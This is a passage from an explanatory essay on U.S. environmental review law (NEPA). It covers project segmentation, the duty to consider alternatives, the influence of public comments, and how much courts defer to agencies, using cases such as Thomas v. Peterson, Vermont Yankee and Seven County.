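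Justice Thurgood Marshall, dissenting in part, thought the ruling would prevent courts from stepping in until it was too late for a good remedy. He wanted judges to be able to order an agency to start a study early in a few cases where the agency was likely to act and the danger of having no study was great. He supported a test that depended partly on whether the agency was already making commitments that ruled out options.

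### The logging road

The Council on Environmental Quality's 1978 rules added a test that depended less on timing, requiring agencies to study "connected actions" together. The D.C. Circuit summarised the definition in *Delaware Riverkeeper Network v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2014). Actions are connected if one triggers another, if one cannot go ahead without another, or if they are interdependent parts of a larger action that justifies them.

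The leading case is the Ninth Circuit's *Thomas v. Peterson* (1985). The Forest Service planned a gravel road into Jersey Jack, a roadless area between two protected wildernesses in Idaho, so that loggers could reach the timber. Its EA for the road left out the logging. It then wrote separate EAs for the timber sales, none of which covered the road or the other sales. Each time it found no significant impact, so it never wrote an EIS.

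The court ordered one EIS for the road and the sales. AASHTO's *Thomas v. Peterson*, a case summary from the association of state highway officials, quotes the central finding that the sales could not happen without the road and the Service would not have built the road without the sales. The Service argued that the sales were too speculative to analyse. The court replied that they were definite enough to justify building the road, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Thomas v. Peterson*.

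That reply would also have helped with the forest road. An agency that uses a later stage to justify building the first should also count the later stage's harm.

The opponents also said that the road would cost more than the timber was worth, but the court held that the law allowed this. Once the Service had paid for the road, a study of a single timber sale could leave out that cost and make the sale look profitable. The comparison between logging Jersey Jack and leaving it without roads belonged in the combined EIS.

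That comparison is harder when a road already exists. In 1986 a trial judge held that rebuilding a forest road in Montana was not connected to the nearby timber sales. The Environmental Law Reporter (1986) reproduces the judge's comment that the option of building no road "obviously, was not available here". Two years later the Ninth Circuit found that the Forest Service had violated NEPA (*Save the Yaak Comm. v. Block*, Environmental Law Reporter). The Service could not choose to have no road, but it could have improved the road less, and how much improvement the road needed depended on how much timber the Service planned to sell.

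### Where a highway project ends

Almost every road leads to another road, so a rule that treated all connected roads as one project would have no natural stopping point. Under the Federal Highway Administration's own tests, a project needs "logical termini" (sensible end points) and independent utility, and it must not restrict the consideration of alternatives (Kranz and Perls 2025, *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County*).

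The last test matters most for the forest road. The west section could end at a small town and carry enough local traffic to be worth building, but still leave the middle section with no route except through the forest.

The D.C. Circuit used similar tests in *Taxpayers Watchdog v. Stanley* (1987), where planners had dropped a long subway line and proposed a shorter one. The court let the agency study the short line without the possible extensions. It also checked that the short line did not irretrievably commit federal money to closely related projects.

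End points are hard to choose in a city. In another 1987 case, about widening some 16 miles of Interstate 270 near Washington, the same court noted that 45% of the traffic neither began nor ended its trip at the city's ring road, so stopping the project there would have been no more logical than stopping it elsewhere. The court added that every part of a highway network helps traffic on other parts, so if shared benefits were enough to combine projects, no road could be treated as a separate project.

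The proposer's plans can also limit the scope of a lawsuit. *Sierra Club v. Hodel* concerned a county's plan to widen the Burr Trail, a 66-mile dirt road in Utah. The case covered only 28 miles of the road because the county had no current plans for construction on the rest.

### Four pipeline projects or one

Tennessee Gas owned a pipeline that carried gas from Pennsylvania to New Jersey. Between 2010 and 2013, it carried out four projects to add wider pipe alongside the old pipe on the eastern part of the line, which was almost 200 miles long. *Delaware Riverkeeper* concerned the third project.

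| Project | New pipe | Status while the Commission reviewed the third project |
|---|---|---|
| First | About 130 miles | Under construction |
| Second | 6.8 miles | Under review for the first six months |
| Third | 40 miles | Under review |
| Fourth | 7.9 miles | Under review for the last six months |

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission wrote an environmental assessment for the third project without considering the other three, and found no significant impact. The challengers said that this project had cleared 265 acres of forest and that the four projects together had permanently deforested 628 acres.

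The Commission argued that each project was separate because the company had signed separate contracts for the gas each would carry. The D.C. Circuit disagreed. All the gas passed through all the new sections, so the third project had no customers of its own. The Commission's reasoning would have allowed the company to split the line into hundred-yard pieces, as long as it had a contract for each.

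The projects also depended on each other financially. The first added 350,000 dekatherms of capacity a day (a dekatherm is roughly 1,000 cubic feet of gas), or about 2,700 for each mile of new pipe. The third, which also included better compressors, added 636,000, or almost 16,000 a mile. As with the forest road, the earlier project made the later one look inexpensive. The company told the Commission that the third project was cheap because the more expensive work had already been done in the first.

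The court stressed the timing. If the first project had been in service for ten years, the third might have counted as independent. A proposer could therefore avoid the rule by waiting. But the first project would have to be useful on its own in the meantime, which is what the independence test is supposed to check.

Tennessee Gas said it had not known at the start that it would upgrade the whole line, and the court accepted that this might be true. If so, nobody could have compared the full upgrade with its alternatives before work began. By the third project, filling the gaps between the new sections was the obvious choice.

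The ruling came too late to change the project much. Courthouse News reported that the company had finished the upgrade the year before and was already using it. Judge Janice Rogers Brown, who agreed with the result, thought the segmentation ruling could in practice achieve only a fuller study of cumulative effects.

### Why agencies decide in stages

Deciding in stages can lead to better decisions. Suppose the first section of a road is worth 5 points on its own. The second is worth 60 if traffic grows and −40 if it doesn't, and the two outcomes are equally likely. Committing to both sections now is worth 5 + 10 = 15 points on average. Building the first and waiting to see whether traffic grows is worth 5 + 30 = 35 on average, because the state can drop the second section if it doesn't.

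Studying every later stage in detail can also waste time, because money runs out and plans change, as the subway planners found. Fixing a dangerous junction should not have to wait for a study of the next 30 miles of road.

But an agency can decide in stages and still compare the whole project with its alternatives at the start. It can first write a broad study that compares the road with widening the old one, improving the railway or doing nothing, then choose the exact route of each section in a narrower study. The Interior Department did something like this for coal, with one statement on the national leasing programme and others on particular mines.

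This approach fails if each study leaves the main question to another. In the EIS for its 1974 timber plan, which covered the whole Idaho forest, the Forest Service promised to write a separate plan and EIS for each area before anyone developed the parts without roads. It wrote ten of these, but none for Jersey Jack, where the later studies covered only the road or a single timber sale.

Combining everything in one study can hide alternatives too. Suppose the west and east sections each gained 30 points and the middle section lost 20. A study that compared only the full road with no road would show a gain of 40 and miss the gain of 60 from building the west and east sections but stopping at the forest. A combined study should therefore include alternatives in which only some sections are built.

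### The tests since 2025

When the Council withdrew its rules in April 2025, it removed the government-wide definition of connected actions that *Thomas* and *Delaware Riverkeeper* both relied on. *Kleppe* still applies because it interprets the statute itself, but mainly to proposals pending together. The withdrawal did not remove the highway tests, which came from a separate agency's rules.

The Supreme Court's *Seven County* decision followed in May 2025. According to SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*, the Court held that the regulator of a Utah railway did not have to study oil projects "separate in time or place" from the railway. The decision also gives agencies broad latitude to draw a "manageable line" around the project they are reviewing. Kranz and Perls think this could blur the difference between a separate project and an unlawfully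 divided one, since courts will now defer to an agency's view of where a project ends.

The facts of *Seven County* differ clearly from those of the pipeline case. The railway regulator had no authority over oil wells, whereas the same company owned all four pipeline projects and the same Commission had to approve each. But the Commission had defended its review partly by saying that the other projects' construction effects were "separated by time and distance", which is close to the Supreme Court's later wording. The D.C. Circuit found in 2014 that the record did not support this claim. A court hearing the case now would owe the Commission more deference on that question.

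The reasoning in *Thomas* is also less secure, because the regulator could leave the wells out even though more oil production was the undisputed purpose of the Utah railway. Showing that a later project is the reason for the first one may therefore no longer be enough. Challengers in a case like Jersey Jack would do better to stress that the Forest Service controls the timber sales as well as the road.

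Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues "Course-Correcting" NEPA Decision* says the ruling "breaks little new ground", and *Kleppe* already required courts to defer to agencies on how far a combined study should reach. But lower courts are widely using the new ruling's language. WilmerHale's *One Year After Seven County* (2026), a law firm's review of 44 decisions on all kinds of NEPA disputes, found that agencies won more than 80% of them. Courts consistently let agencies leave out projects that were distant in time or place, or that depended on future events. Some judges inferred where the agency had drawn its line, then deferred to it.

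The firm found that agencies can still lose, especially under the older procedures, if they ignore obviously adjacent projects when they study cumulative effects. The rule against segmentation can also help an agency. In the Willow ruling, soon after *Seven County*, the court accepted that rule as a justification for the Bureau's narrow list of alternatives.

The town could try splitting its project by building an approach road to the edge of the marsh with local money, two years before asking for federal help with the bridge. Under the older tests, the road and bridge would clearly count as one project, because a road that stops at a marsh is not much use without a bridge. Now the federal official might call the road a separate project and leave it out of her study. She would still have to decide about the bridge with the road already there, and choosing the old site would mean abandoning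 the new road.

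## Who has to think of the missing alternative

No matter how the town keeps the repair-and-buses option (80) out of the study, the official can consider it only if someone brings it up. The law could make the agency responsible for finding such options, so that it loses in court if it overlooks a good one, or it could make the bridge's opponents responsible, so that they lose if they speak up too late. Courts at first gave most of this responsibility to the agency but have since shifted much of it to the opponents.

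### Options that belong to somebody else

In June 1971 President Nixon told the Interior Department to speed up offshore oil leasing. The department proposed to lease about 80 tracts of seabed, mostly off eastern Louisiana, and wrote a 67-page EIS that was frank about the danger of oil spills. A witness from the Audubon Society, a conservation group, complained that the draft endorsed the sale even though its contents strongly supported the opposite decision. But the department wrote little about other ways of getting energy. It treated one of them, ending the quotas on oil imports, as outside its remit because the quotas involved national security.

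In the D.C. Circuit's *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. Morton* (1972), Judge Harold Leventhal held that the Interior Department had to describe the environmental effects of ending oil import quotas, even though only the President or Congress could end them, because both would receive the statement and needed the comparison. He also held that an agency may not ignore an option because it solves only part of the problem. Retiming the town's traffic signals, for example, might remove only a third of the delay, but three lanes might then be enough.

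Leventhal limited the duty with a "rule of reason". The agency had to cover reasonably available options in enough detail for a reasoned choice, but not remote ones, such as an option that depended on repealing the antitrust laws. According to the Environmental Law Reporter (1972), the court dismissed some of the plaintiffs' suggestions as too speculative, because NEPA does not require a "crystal ball" inquiry.

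It is hard to tell in advance which alternatives are remote. *The Purpose and Scope of the Duty to Discuss Alternatives*, a law-journal note from the time, records that Nixon suspended the oil quotas from 1 May 1973, less than 16 months after the ruling.

Leventhal stressed that the lease sale was part of a national energy plan, and he might have expected less from the study of a single dam or bridge. Still, his reasoning fits the town well, because the town council will also read the EIS and can run more buses even though the federal highway official cannot. The 2023 wording of the statute requires an alternative to be feasible, but it does not require that the agency itself be able to carry it out. This part of *Morton* may therefore still apply.

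### Moving the burden to the objectors

Consumers Power, a utility, wanted to build two nuclear reactors at Midland, Michigan. An opposition group called Saginaw commented that the draft EIS ignored energy conservation. If people used less electricity, the region might not need reactors of that size. The nuclear regulator's licensing board called conservation "beyond our province", much as the Interior Department had with the oil quotas. The D.C. Circuit held that the omission made the EIS defective.

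The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision without dissent in *Vermont Yankee Nuclear Power Corp. v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1978), named after a companion case about another reactor. Justice William Rehnquist wrote that an agency does not fail merely by leaving out some alternative "conceivable by the mind of man". People who want an option studied must take part in a way that makes their position clear to the agency. Saginaw had filed 119 environmental contentions, 17 of them supposedly about conservation, but introduced no evidence for them. Environmental Law Reporter's *Vermont Yankee* (1978) quotes the Court's complaint about "judicial intervention run riot".

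The D.C. Circuit and the Supreme Court disagreed about how much an objector has to do. The D.C. Circuit thought an objector only had to draw the agency's attention to a plausible option, which the agency should then investigate. The Supreme Court let the agency require objectors to show enough to make reasonable minds inquire further. Binder (2020), in *NEPA at 50*, uses *Calvert Cliffs* and *Vermont Yankee* to represent a lasting split between the lower courts and the Supreme Court.

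Rehnquist had a fair point about hindsight. The regulator's boards ruled before the oil embargo of October 1973, when few planners thought of conservation as a substitute for a power station. It would be harsh to cancel a permit because officials had failed to predict a view that became common two years later. But unfamiliar options are the hardest to raise under this rule, and they are also the ones an agency is least likely to think of by itself. An objector who proposes an idea nobody has tried may have to produce her own figures, whereas she could borrow someone else's for a three-lane bridge.

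*Department of Transportation v. Public Citizen* (2004) concerned safety rules for Mexican lorries entering the United States. The agency's EA compared only issuing the rules with not issuing them, and the challengers said it should have covered more alternatives. Justice Thomas, who had also written *Burlington*, held for a unanimous Supreme Court that they had forfeited this objection because none of them had suggested an alternative in their comments. Lawyers call this rule "issue waiver", and the 2026 act appears to tighten it. A similar condition can apply before a dispute reaches court. The University of Nevada, Reno Extension warns users of public land that they can join the appeal process only if they commented in time.

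The argument for waiver is mostly that it prevents ambushes. A group that knows of a better route and saves it for the lawsuit can delay the town's project by two years over something the agency might have dealt with in a page. Bennon and Wilson describe a game of "cat and mouse". Judges defer less to an agency about alternatives it never studied, so opponents search for unstudied ones and agencies try to study everything. Waiver stops the late ambush, but opponents can still put 40 options in their comments and see which one the agency forgets.

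The argument against making residents find the missing alternative is that the work is most expensive for them, unless a residents' group has already organised. Suppose the buses would be worth $50 more than the marsh bridge to each of 2,000 residents, or $100,000 in total, and an engineer would charge $20,000 to work out the details. Hiring her would be worthwhile for the residents as a group, but no single resident would gain enough to pay her fee alone. The town could do the work for less because it already employs engineers and owns the traffic model.

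It would be sensible for outsiders to name the option and say roughly why it might work, and for the agency to do the engineering. The D.C. Circuit wanted something close to this in the Midland case. This division of work would have helped McElfish's apple farmer, who knew where the railway could go but presumably not what it would cost.

### What the agency already knows

Thomas left an exception in *Public Citizen*. The agency still has primary responsibility for complying with NEPA, and a flaw may be "so obvious" that nobody needs to point it out.

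The Ninth Circuit applied the exception in *'Ilio'ulaokalani Coalition v. Rumsfeld* (2006). The Army wanted to convert an infantry brigade in Hawaii into one built around Strykers, eight-wheeled armoured vehicles. It wrote a broad EIS on modernising its forces and a narrower one on the changes in Hawaii. Neither compared Hawaii with bases elsewhere. When Native Hawaiian groups sued, the Army argued that they had waived the objection. The court disagreed, because the Army's records showed that it already knew about the omission. The Army then compared Hawaii with Alaska and Colorado, and chose Hawaii again in 2008.

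It makes sense that an agency cannot complain of being surprised by something in its own files. But if the exception depends on those files, it gives the agency a reason not to look. If the town's engineers sketched a three-lane bridge and sent the sketch to the federal official, a resident who forgot to mention it can still sue. If they kept the sketch at the town hall, she may not be able to sue, and the official will not know about the option either. Something like this could have happened in Toledo with the confidential report by Burlington's consultants.

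Courts could close the gap by asking what a competent agency would have noticed, regardless of what is in the record. The word "obvious" can be read that way, though it also makes it easier for courts to judge agencies in hindsight, which bothered Rehnquist.

### Two suggestions about the same coal

The Forest Service bans road-building on some national forest land in Colorado, but it made an exception for 19,700 acres so that coal companies could build temporary roads. A court cancelled the exception in 2014, and the Forest Service set about adopting it again with a new EIS. The land had three parts, called Pilot Knob, Sunset and Flatirons. Conservation groups commented on the draft, asking the Service to study an option that would keep roads out of Pilot Knob and allow them in the other two. The Service declined. These were the options:

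| Option | Acres kept free of new roads | Coal made accessible (million tons) |
|---|---|---|
| No exception | 19,700 | None |
| Exception without land suitable for wilderness | 7,100 | 95 |
| Exception without Pilot Knob (not studied) | 5,000 | 128 |
| Full exception (chosen) | None | 172 |

In the Tenth Circuit's *High Country Conservation Advocates v. United States Forest Service* (2020), Judge Carlos Lucero held that the Service had to study the Pilot Knob option, which it had rejected to preserve future opportunities for coal mining. Lucero pointed out that this reason would eliminate every option except the full exception. The Service's stated purpose also included conserving roadless land, and the Pilot Knob option partly served both goals.

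The option was more attractive than it looks from the coal figures in the table. The mine at Pilot Knob had stopped producing, and its operator had auctioned off equipment. The valley's only working mine was in Sunset, where its owner wanted to expand. Closing Pilot Knob would therefore have protected winter range for elk, deer and bald eagles without interfering with any mining that seemed likely soon. The government's lawyers argued that the idle mine was a reason to reject the option, since someone might reopen it. The court would not consider this argument because the Service had not given that reason when it dropped the option.

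Judge Paul Kelly dissented. The Service had studied three options and explained why it set aside 12 others, and the Pilot Knob option fell between two of the three. Kelly thought the majority had offered no principle for deciding how different an option must be before an agency has to study it, and had perhaps given opponents a "roadmap" for delay.

He was right that there has to be a limit. An agency that can open or close each of three areas has eight possible plans, and with ten areas it has 1,024. No one can study them all, and a commenter can always find a plan between two others. That is also why a specific comment is useful. The groups had picked one combination, worked out the acres and tons, and given a reason for caring about that area. The majority did not say that the Service also had to study every other combination.

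The same groups lost on another suggestion. When the mine's owner asked to extend its leases, the groups wanted the government to study requiring the owner to flare, or burn off, the methane that escapes from the coal. Burning turns methane into carbon dioxide, which warms the climate less. The agencies replied that they could not assess flaring without engineering designs and data on the gas at each well, and that the federal mine-safety agency would have to approve it. That agency had never approved flaring at a working coal mine.

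All three judges accepted this. The groups argued that the existing mine already supplied enough data, but had no evidence that it did. Any existing data probably belonged to the mining company.

This part of the ruling is harder to reconcile with *Morton*, where an option remained relevant even though somebody else had to approve it. The best distinction is that the President could have ended the oil quotas whenever he liked, while nobody yet knew whether flaring would be safe at this mine. But the timing looks bad, because the Forest Service had said in its earlier study of the road exception that flaring was best considered at the leasing stage, and when that stage came, the agencies said it was best considered later. A trial court then faulted the next agency in line, partly for not exploring flaring properly. By the time the Tenth Circuit ruled, the company was reporting that the mine-safety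 agency had approved a flaring system.

The agencies could have estimated what flaring would achieve if the safety agency allowed it. The approver would have learned more from an uncertain estimate than from three successive referrals to somebody else.

### Whether comments change the list

These cases show what a comment can achieve when a court backs it. Most reviews never reach a court, so the value of commenting usually depends on what agencies do voluntarily. Laura López-Hoffman, an environmental scientist at the University of Arizona, says in an article from the university's Udall Center that NEPA contains "an untested hypothesis", partly about the benefit of public feedback.

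*Quantifying the substantive influence of public comment* (Stava, Thogmartin and colleagues, 2025) examined 108 environmental impact statement processes over 22 years and reports that comments altered the decision in 62% of them. Agencies changed the alternatives in 78 cases and credited comments in 69 of those. They changed their plans for reducing harm in 45 cases and credited comments in all of them.

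Sixty-nine out of 108 is 64%, which is higher than the overall figure of 62%, so the overall figure cannot simply include every case with at least one credited change. It presumably reflects a stricter test of what counts as altering a decision.

The gap is larger in the figures for the agency's preferred alternative. According to the abstract, 11% of cases led to "an entirely new preferred alternative", which would be about 12 out of 108, but agencies selected a new preferred alternative in 21 out of 104, or 20%. The word "entirely" may explain the difference. Perhaps 12 agencies adopted an option that had not been in the draft, and the other nine switched to one that had. The abstract does not define either term, so this is a guess. If it is right, the 11% is the better measure of how often outsiders supply an option that the agency selects.

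By either figure, comments changed the list of options much more often than they changed the preferred option. Some changes to the list may be small. If the town gives the marsh bridge a longer span to save a few acres, the bridge's score might rise from 50 to 53. That would be a real improvement and would count as a modified alternative, but the official would still not have heard about the buses.

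Ulibarri, Scott and Perez-Figueroa reached a much gloomier result in *How does stakeholder involvement affect environmental impact assessment?* (2019). They studied 27 water and energy projects in California, training a neural network to sort sentences into seven topics, such as water, habitat and climate change. They then measured how much of each draft EIS, set of comments and final EIS dealt with each topic. The comments often emphasised different topics from the draft, but the final versions barely shifted towards those topics, and none of the changes was statistically distinguishable from zero.

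The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Suppose a 500-page draft has 100 pages on water, and the agency adds a new alternative in response to a comment. The addition takes 25 pages, five of them on water. Water then takes up 105 of the final version's 525 pages, which is 20%, the same share as in the draft. The network would show no change in emphasis, even if the agency ended up choosing the new alternative.

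Ulibarri and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem, which is that an agency could reverse its conclusion about an endangered species without changing the number of words. They read some of the statements by hand and saw no major reversals, which is somewhat reassuring. They also left out the appendices where agencies reply to comments. That was reasonable, since they wanted to know whether the main analysis had changed, but their measure would miss most of the changes that Stava and colleagues counted.

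### What the credit is worth

An agency must respond to comments, and "we changed it because you asked" is about the most agreeable response it can give. But it might have cut a project because the applicant's budget shrank or its own lawyers were nervous, and then found a comment asking for the same thing. When a large project has hundreds of comments, at least one will usually match the change.

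In the study, agencies credited comments for all 45 changes to mitigation and all 21 new preferred alternatives. That consistency is a little suspicious, because when agencies credit comments every time, readers can't tell from the credit in which cases the comments mattered. The nine cases in which agencies changed the alternatives without crediting anyone are more reassuring, because they show that agencies don't give credit automatically.

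Applicants can also ask for more than they want because they expect a cut. A developer who wants 100 wind turbines and expects to lose half can propose 200. The comments will then appear to have halved the project, even though the developer got the number it wanted.

The Lava Ridge wind project in Idaho shows how hard it is to tell whether a comment period changed an agency's plan. According to The Spokesman-Review's *Lava Ridge Wind Project moves forward*, the original plan covered 197,000 acres, and the Bureau of Land Management's final review chose a version nearly half that size after considering input from landowners, ranchers, tribes and public officials. Wyoming Public Media's *BLM says final Lava Ridge EIS reflects community feedback* (2024) reported that critics were still sceptical. The new plan would put the turbines nine miles from Minidoka, where the government imprisoned Japanese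 Americans during the Second World War. The Bureau may well have moved them because people objected. But tribes and elected officials have other ways to reach a federal agency, and they might have got the same result without a comment period.

The study may also miss some influence. The public can shape the options during scoping, before there is a draft to compare with the final version. Agencies also learn what people will object to and adjust in advance, as Taylor's theory predicts. In either case, a better draft would leave less for comments to change.

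In an opinion article about their results, Stava, Emerson and colleagues write that the public's ideas "led" agencies to make substantive changes. This claim is stronger than their evidence, which is about what agencies said. When an agency credits a comment for a change, I think that is good evidence that somebody asked for the change, but much weaker evidence that the agency would not otherwise have made it. It would help to know how many of the 69 credited changes added an alternative that appeared nowhere in the agency's papers until a commenter proposed it.

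It also matters whose comments these were. Ulibarri and colleagues cite Eckerd (2014), who found that agencies gave more than half of comments only minimal acknowledgement and were more likely to respond substantively to organised groups than to individual residents. A wildlife agency or a national campaign group may be quite good at getting an option added. The resident who rides the bus has the same right to suggest one by the same deadline, but probably a worse chance of getting an answer.

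## What courts do when the alternatives are weak

If an agency ignores an option a resident suggested, or dismisses it in a sentence, her last resort is a lawsuit. The judge then applies the hard-look test, which for alternatives means checking whether the agency overlooked a reasonable option, whether it explained why it rejected others, and whether the evidence in its file supports that explanation.

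The challenger has to prove that the analysis is flawed. According to the Congressional Research Service, a court can fault an agency that "entirely failed" to consider an important part of the problem, or whose explanation contradicts its own evidence. An agency can discuss a rejected option briefly, but it has to give its reasons before it decides. Judges disregard better reasons that the agency's lawyers think of later, as the Forest Service found when it tried to defend leaving out the Pilot Knob option.

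Suppose the town rejects the four-lane bridge on the old site because detours would cost drivers $40 million. A judge will not make her own traffic forecast, so the town will probably win if the consultants explained how they got $40 million, even if the residents' engineer puts the cost at $20 million. The town will probably lose if the consultants put the cost at $4 million in their own report, or if there is no report. Judges applying this test are therefore much better at catching a missing or contradictory reason than a mistaken one.

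### How often agencies lost before 2025

*A review of recent NEPA alternatives analysis case law* (Smith 2007) examined federal appeals court decisions from 1996 to 2005 on challenges to agencies' alternatives. Agencies won 30 of the 37 cases, or 81%. Challengers most often argued that the agency had left out reasonable alternatives, and next most often that it had improperly defined the purpose and need. Smith saw little support in these results for calls to amend the law to clarify the requirement.

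Agencies may have done better on alternatives than on NEPA disputes in general. In *Recent NEPA Cases (2004)*, Swartz counted 26 federal court decisions from that year on all kinds of NEPA claims, and the government won 16 of them (62%). But this count covers only one year, and the two samples cover different sets of courts.

Agencies' 81% win rate suggests that appeals courts were already fairly deferential about alternatives before the Supreme Court told them to defer more. It doesn't show that 81% of agencies offered good alternatives, because a judge can uphold a mediocre set of options if the agency explained it adequately.

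### The Utah railway

The Uinta Basin in Utah has large reserves of waxy crude oil, which lorries haul out over narrow mountain roads. In 2020 seven counties asked the Surface Transportation Board, the federal railway regulator, to approve an 88-mile line that would connect the basin to the national network. The Board compared several routes, collected more than 1,900 comments and approved the railway in December 2021.

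The agency estimated that the extra oil could cause emissions equal to 0.04% to 0.1% of the world's total. But it did not study the new drilling and refining in detail, and in 2023 the D.C. Circuit cancelled the approval, largely for that reason.

The Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). All eight justices who took part agreed on the result, and Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote for five of them. He held that the Board could leave out the oil projects, which were separate from the railway and which the Board had no power to regulate. If a highway might lead someone to build houses nearby, the highway agency need not study the effects of the houses. It must still consider the highway's own effects, including distant or delayed ones such as run-off that harms fish miles downstream.

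Kavanaugh also held that the D.C. Circuit had not deferred enough to the Board. He wrote that courts should give agencies "substantial deference" and not "micromanage" choices within "a broad zone of reasonableness".

The justices had agreed to decide only whether the Board had to study the oil wells and refineries, but Kavanaugh's account of deference also covers alternatives. He wrote that an EIS must identify "feasible alternatives", and that deciding whether an option is feasible requires the kind of predictive or scientific judgement to which courts should defer most. He listed "more exploration of alternatives" among the burdens that intrusive judges had created.

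Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the other three justices, reached the same result on narrower grounds. Railways must carry any goods on reasonable request, and the law strongly favours approving new lines. She therefore concluded that the Board could not lawfully have refused this line because of harms caused by oil companies and refineries, so studying those harms would not have given it information it could act on. She thought the majority had relied unnecessarily on policy arguments.

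Under Sotomayor's approach, an agency's duty to study a harm depends on its power to prevent that harm. If highway law let the federal official refuse to fund the marsh bridge because it would bring houses to the far bank, Sotomayor would be more likely than Kavanaugh to expect the official to study the houses, along with the options that would bring fewer.

### An oil field with three options

In 2013 a group of energy companies proposed drilling 5,000 wells over ten years in Converse County, Wyoming. The Bureau of Land Management's EIS studied three options: no new drilling, the companies' plan, and the same number of wells with measures such as grouping them on fewer sites. The Bureau approved the companies' plan in December 2020.

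Commenters had asked for a slower pace, with a limit on how many wells the companies could drill each year. The Bureau dropped the idea without detailed study. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Powder River Basin Resource Council v. U.S. Dept. of the Interior*, decided in February 2026, Judge Tanya Chutkan went through its reasons one at a time:

| The Bureau's reason for dropping a slower pace | Chutkan's answer |
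|---|---|
| It conflicts with the project's purpose | The purpose statement allowed changes to the plan and called for avoiding harm where possible |
| The Bureau cannot restrict companies that already hold leases | Federal leasing law lets the government control the timing and pace of drilling |
| It would not resolve a known conflict over resources | NEPA also covers options that reduce general environmental harm, such as air pollution |
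| The limit could not apply to about a third of the area | It could apply to the other two-thirds |
| The option with fewer drilling sites already covers it | That option had the same number of wells, drilled at the same rate |

The Bureau's lawyers had a better argument. Federal, state and private land are mixed together in the area, so companies could drill faster on the other land and cancel out the limit. Chutkan would not consider this because the Bureau had not said it in the EIS.

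The worry is reasonable, but a study could have tested it. If the companies spread 5,000 wells evenly over the area and the ten years, they would drill about 333 a year where the Bureau could set a limit and 167 elsewhere. Halving drilling where the Bureau could set a limit would remove about 167 wells a year. To make up for that, the companies would have to double their drilling on the remaining third of the area, and a study could have examined whether they had the leases and rigs to do it.

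Chutkan also faulted how the Bureau rejected stronger limits on greenhouse gases. Commenters had suggested measures ranging from carbon-neutral operations to better leak detection. The Bureau answered only the most ambitious requests, saying that fully carbon-neutral drilling was not feasible and that companies sometimes had to burn or release gas for safety. It did not say whether companies could reduce leaks.

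The Petroleum Association of Wyoming (2026) complained that the ruling ignored *Seven County*, and Chutkan did not cite it. Wyoming and two oil companies have appealed (Farah, *Oil industry fights Interior court loss on drilling applications*, 2026). In June a judge refused to pause the case during the appeal, calling the appeal "unlikely to succeed" (Mealey's, *Judge Refuses To Stay Case Over BLM's NEPA Violations*, 2026).

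Much of her reasoning could survive even under *Seven County*. Kavanaugh acknowledged that courts decide for themselves what a statute means, so an agency that wrongly believes it has no power to slow drilling gets no deference on that point. A court also doesn't need technical expertise to see that an option with the same number of wells, drilled at the same rate, is not slower.

The argument about drilling elsewhere is different because it is a prediction. If the Bureau puts it in a new EIS with some figures, a court will probably accept it. The Bureau could then approve the same plan from the same three options. The public would gain a written reason it could check and dispute, which has some value, but the comparison would still not include a slower pace.

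### What the win rates can show

Since *Seven County*, agencies have won more than 80% of the cases in WilmerHale's review. *Recent NEPA Case Law (2025)*, by Danko, Hernandez and Wagner, covers that year's appeals court decisions. Its figures imply that agencies won outright in 11 of the 19 cases decided before *Seven County* and in 11 of the 12 decided after it.

The change is harder to see for alternatives. Nine of the 2025 appeals challenged the alternatives, and the courts upheld the agency in all but one, the Willow case. The agencies' success rate was therefore 89%, compared with Smith's 81%, but with only nine cases the difference could easily be chance. Three of the nine came before *Seven County*, and agencies won all three.

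One of those three concerned a forest project in Washington State. The Forest Service had studied only two options in depth, its own proposal and doing nothing. It had briefly discussed and rejected 11 others, including the one the challengers wanted, and the Ninth Circuit found that sufficient. The town's two-option study of the marsh bridge might well have passed too if it included a paragraph on why each of the other options would not work.

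Win rates are also a poor measure of how strict judges are. When judges become more lenient, opponents' lawyers stop bringing the weaker cases. Agencies could then produce much less thorough studies and still win about 80% of the cases brought against them.

### Whether deference removes the check

Supporters of *Seven County* say it stops judges from doing the agency's job. One of them, the Washington Legal Foundation (2025), complains that courts used to fault agencies for not examining "one more potential alternative." Kavanaugh similarly argued that an agency knows better than a court which facts will help it decide.

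Opponents of the ruling can reply that an official who never has to defend a rejection has little reason to resist the proposer's list. If Taylor was right, the agency's own analysts also lose influence over their managers.

The two sides are partly talking about different kinds of deference. A judge can let an agency decide how many options to study and still check its reasons for dropping one. Commenters proposed the slower pace and the leak detection, and Chutkan tested the Bureau's reasons mostly against its own documents, so she was not writing the list of options herself.

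Deference about feasibility is more worrying, because the information often comes from the proposer. The federal official may know more about traffic than a judge does, but that is a good reason to defer to her only if she has used her expertise. If she copied the $40 million detour estimate from the town's consultants, a court that defers to her is deferring to the town. Courts could reasonably ask whether the agency checked the applicant's figures, without deciding whether they are right.

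Some judges still examine an agency's assumptions. WilmerHale describes a post-*Seven County* ruling against the Forest Service in Alaska. The Service had built growth forecasts into the project's purpose, and the court held that this effectively decided the outcome and excluded reasonable alternatives.

### What losing costs the proposer

Even when a judge finds that an agency should have studied another option, the proposer may not lose much. The judge can cancel the approval, but can also leave it in force while the agency corrects the analysis. An injunction, which directly orders someone to stop, is less common because the challenger has to prove more to get one.

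Courts usually weigh how serious the flaw is against how much disruption cancelling the agency's decision would cause. In the Wyoming case, Chutkan thought the Bureau might reasonably choose differently after a proper comparison, and the disruption from waiting for one was, in her view, an ordinary result of NEPA. She cancelled the EIS and the approval based on it, but left existing drilling permits in place because the challengers had not asked her to cancel them. She also said the challengers would need a separate lawsuit to contest 255 newer permits that the Bureau issued after shorter reviews.

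Madison (2026) reports in *Huge Wyoming 5,000-Well Oil Project Loses In Court, But Drilling Continues* that the Bureau kept issuing permits under an older regional plan. An oil company representative told him that drilling now goes ahead permit by permit, and more slowly. The companies may therefore end up drilling at something like the slower pace the Bureau refused to study, though no one has compared that pace with the original project. Maria Katherman, a board member of one of the groups that sued, described the result as "landscape-sized development without a landscape-sized environmental impact statement".

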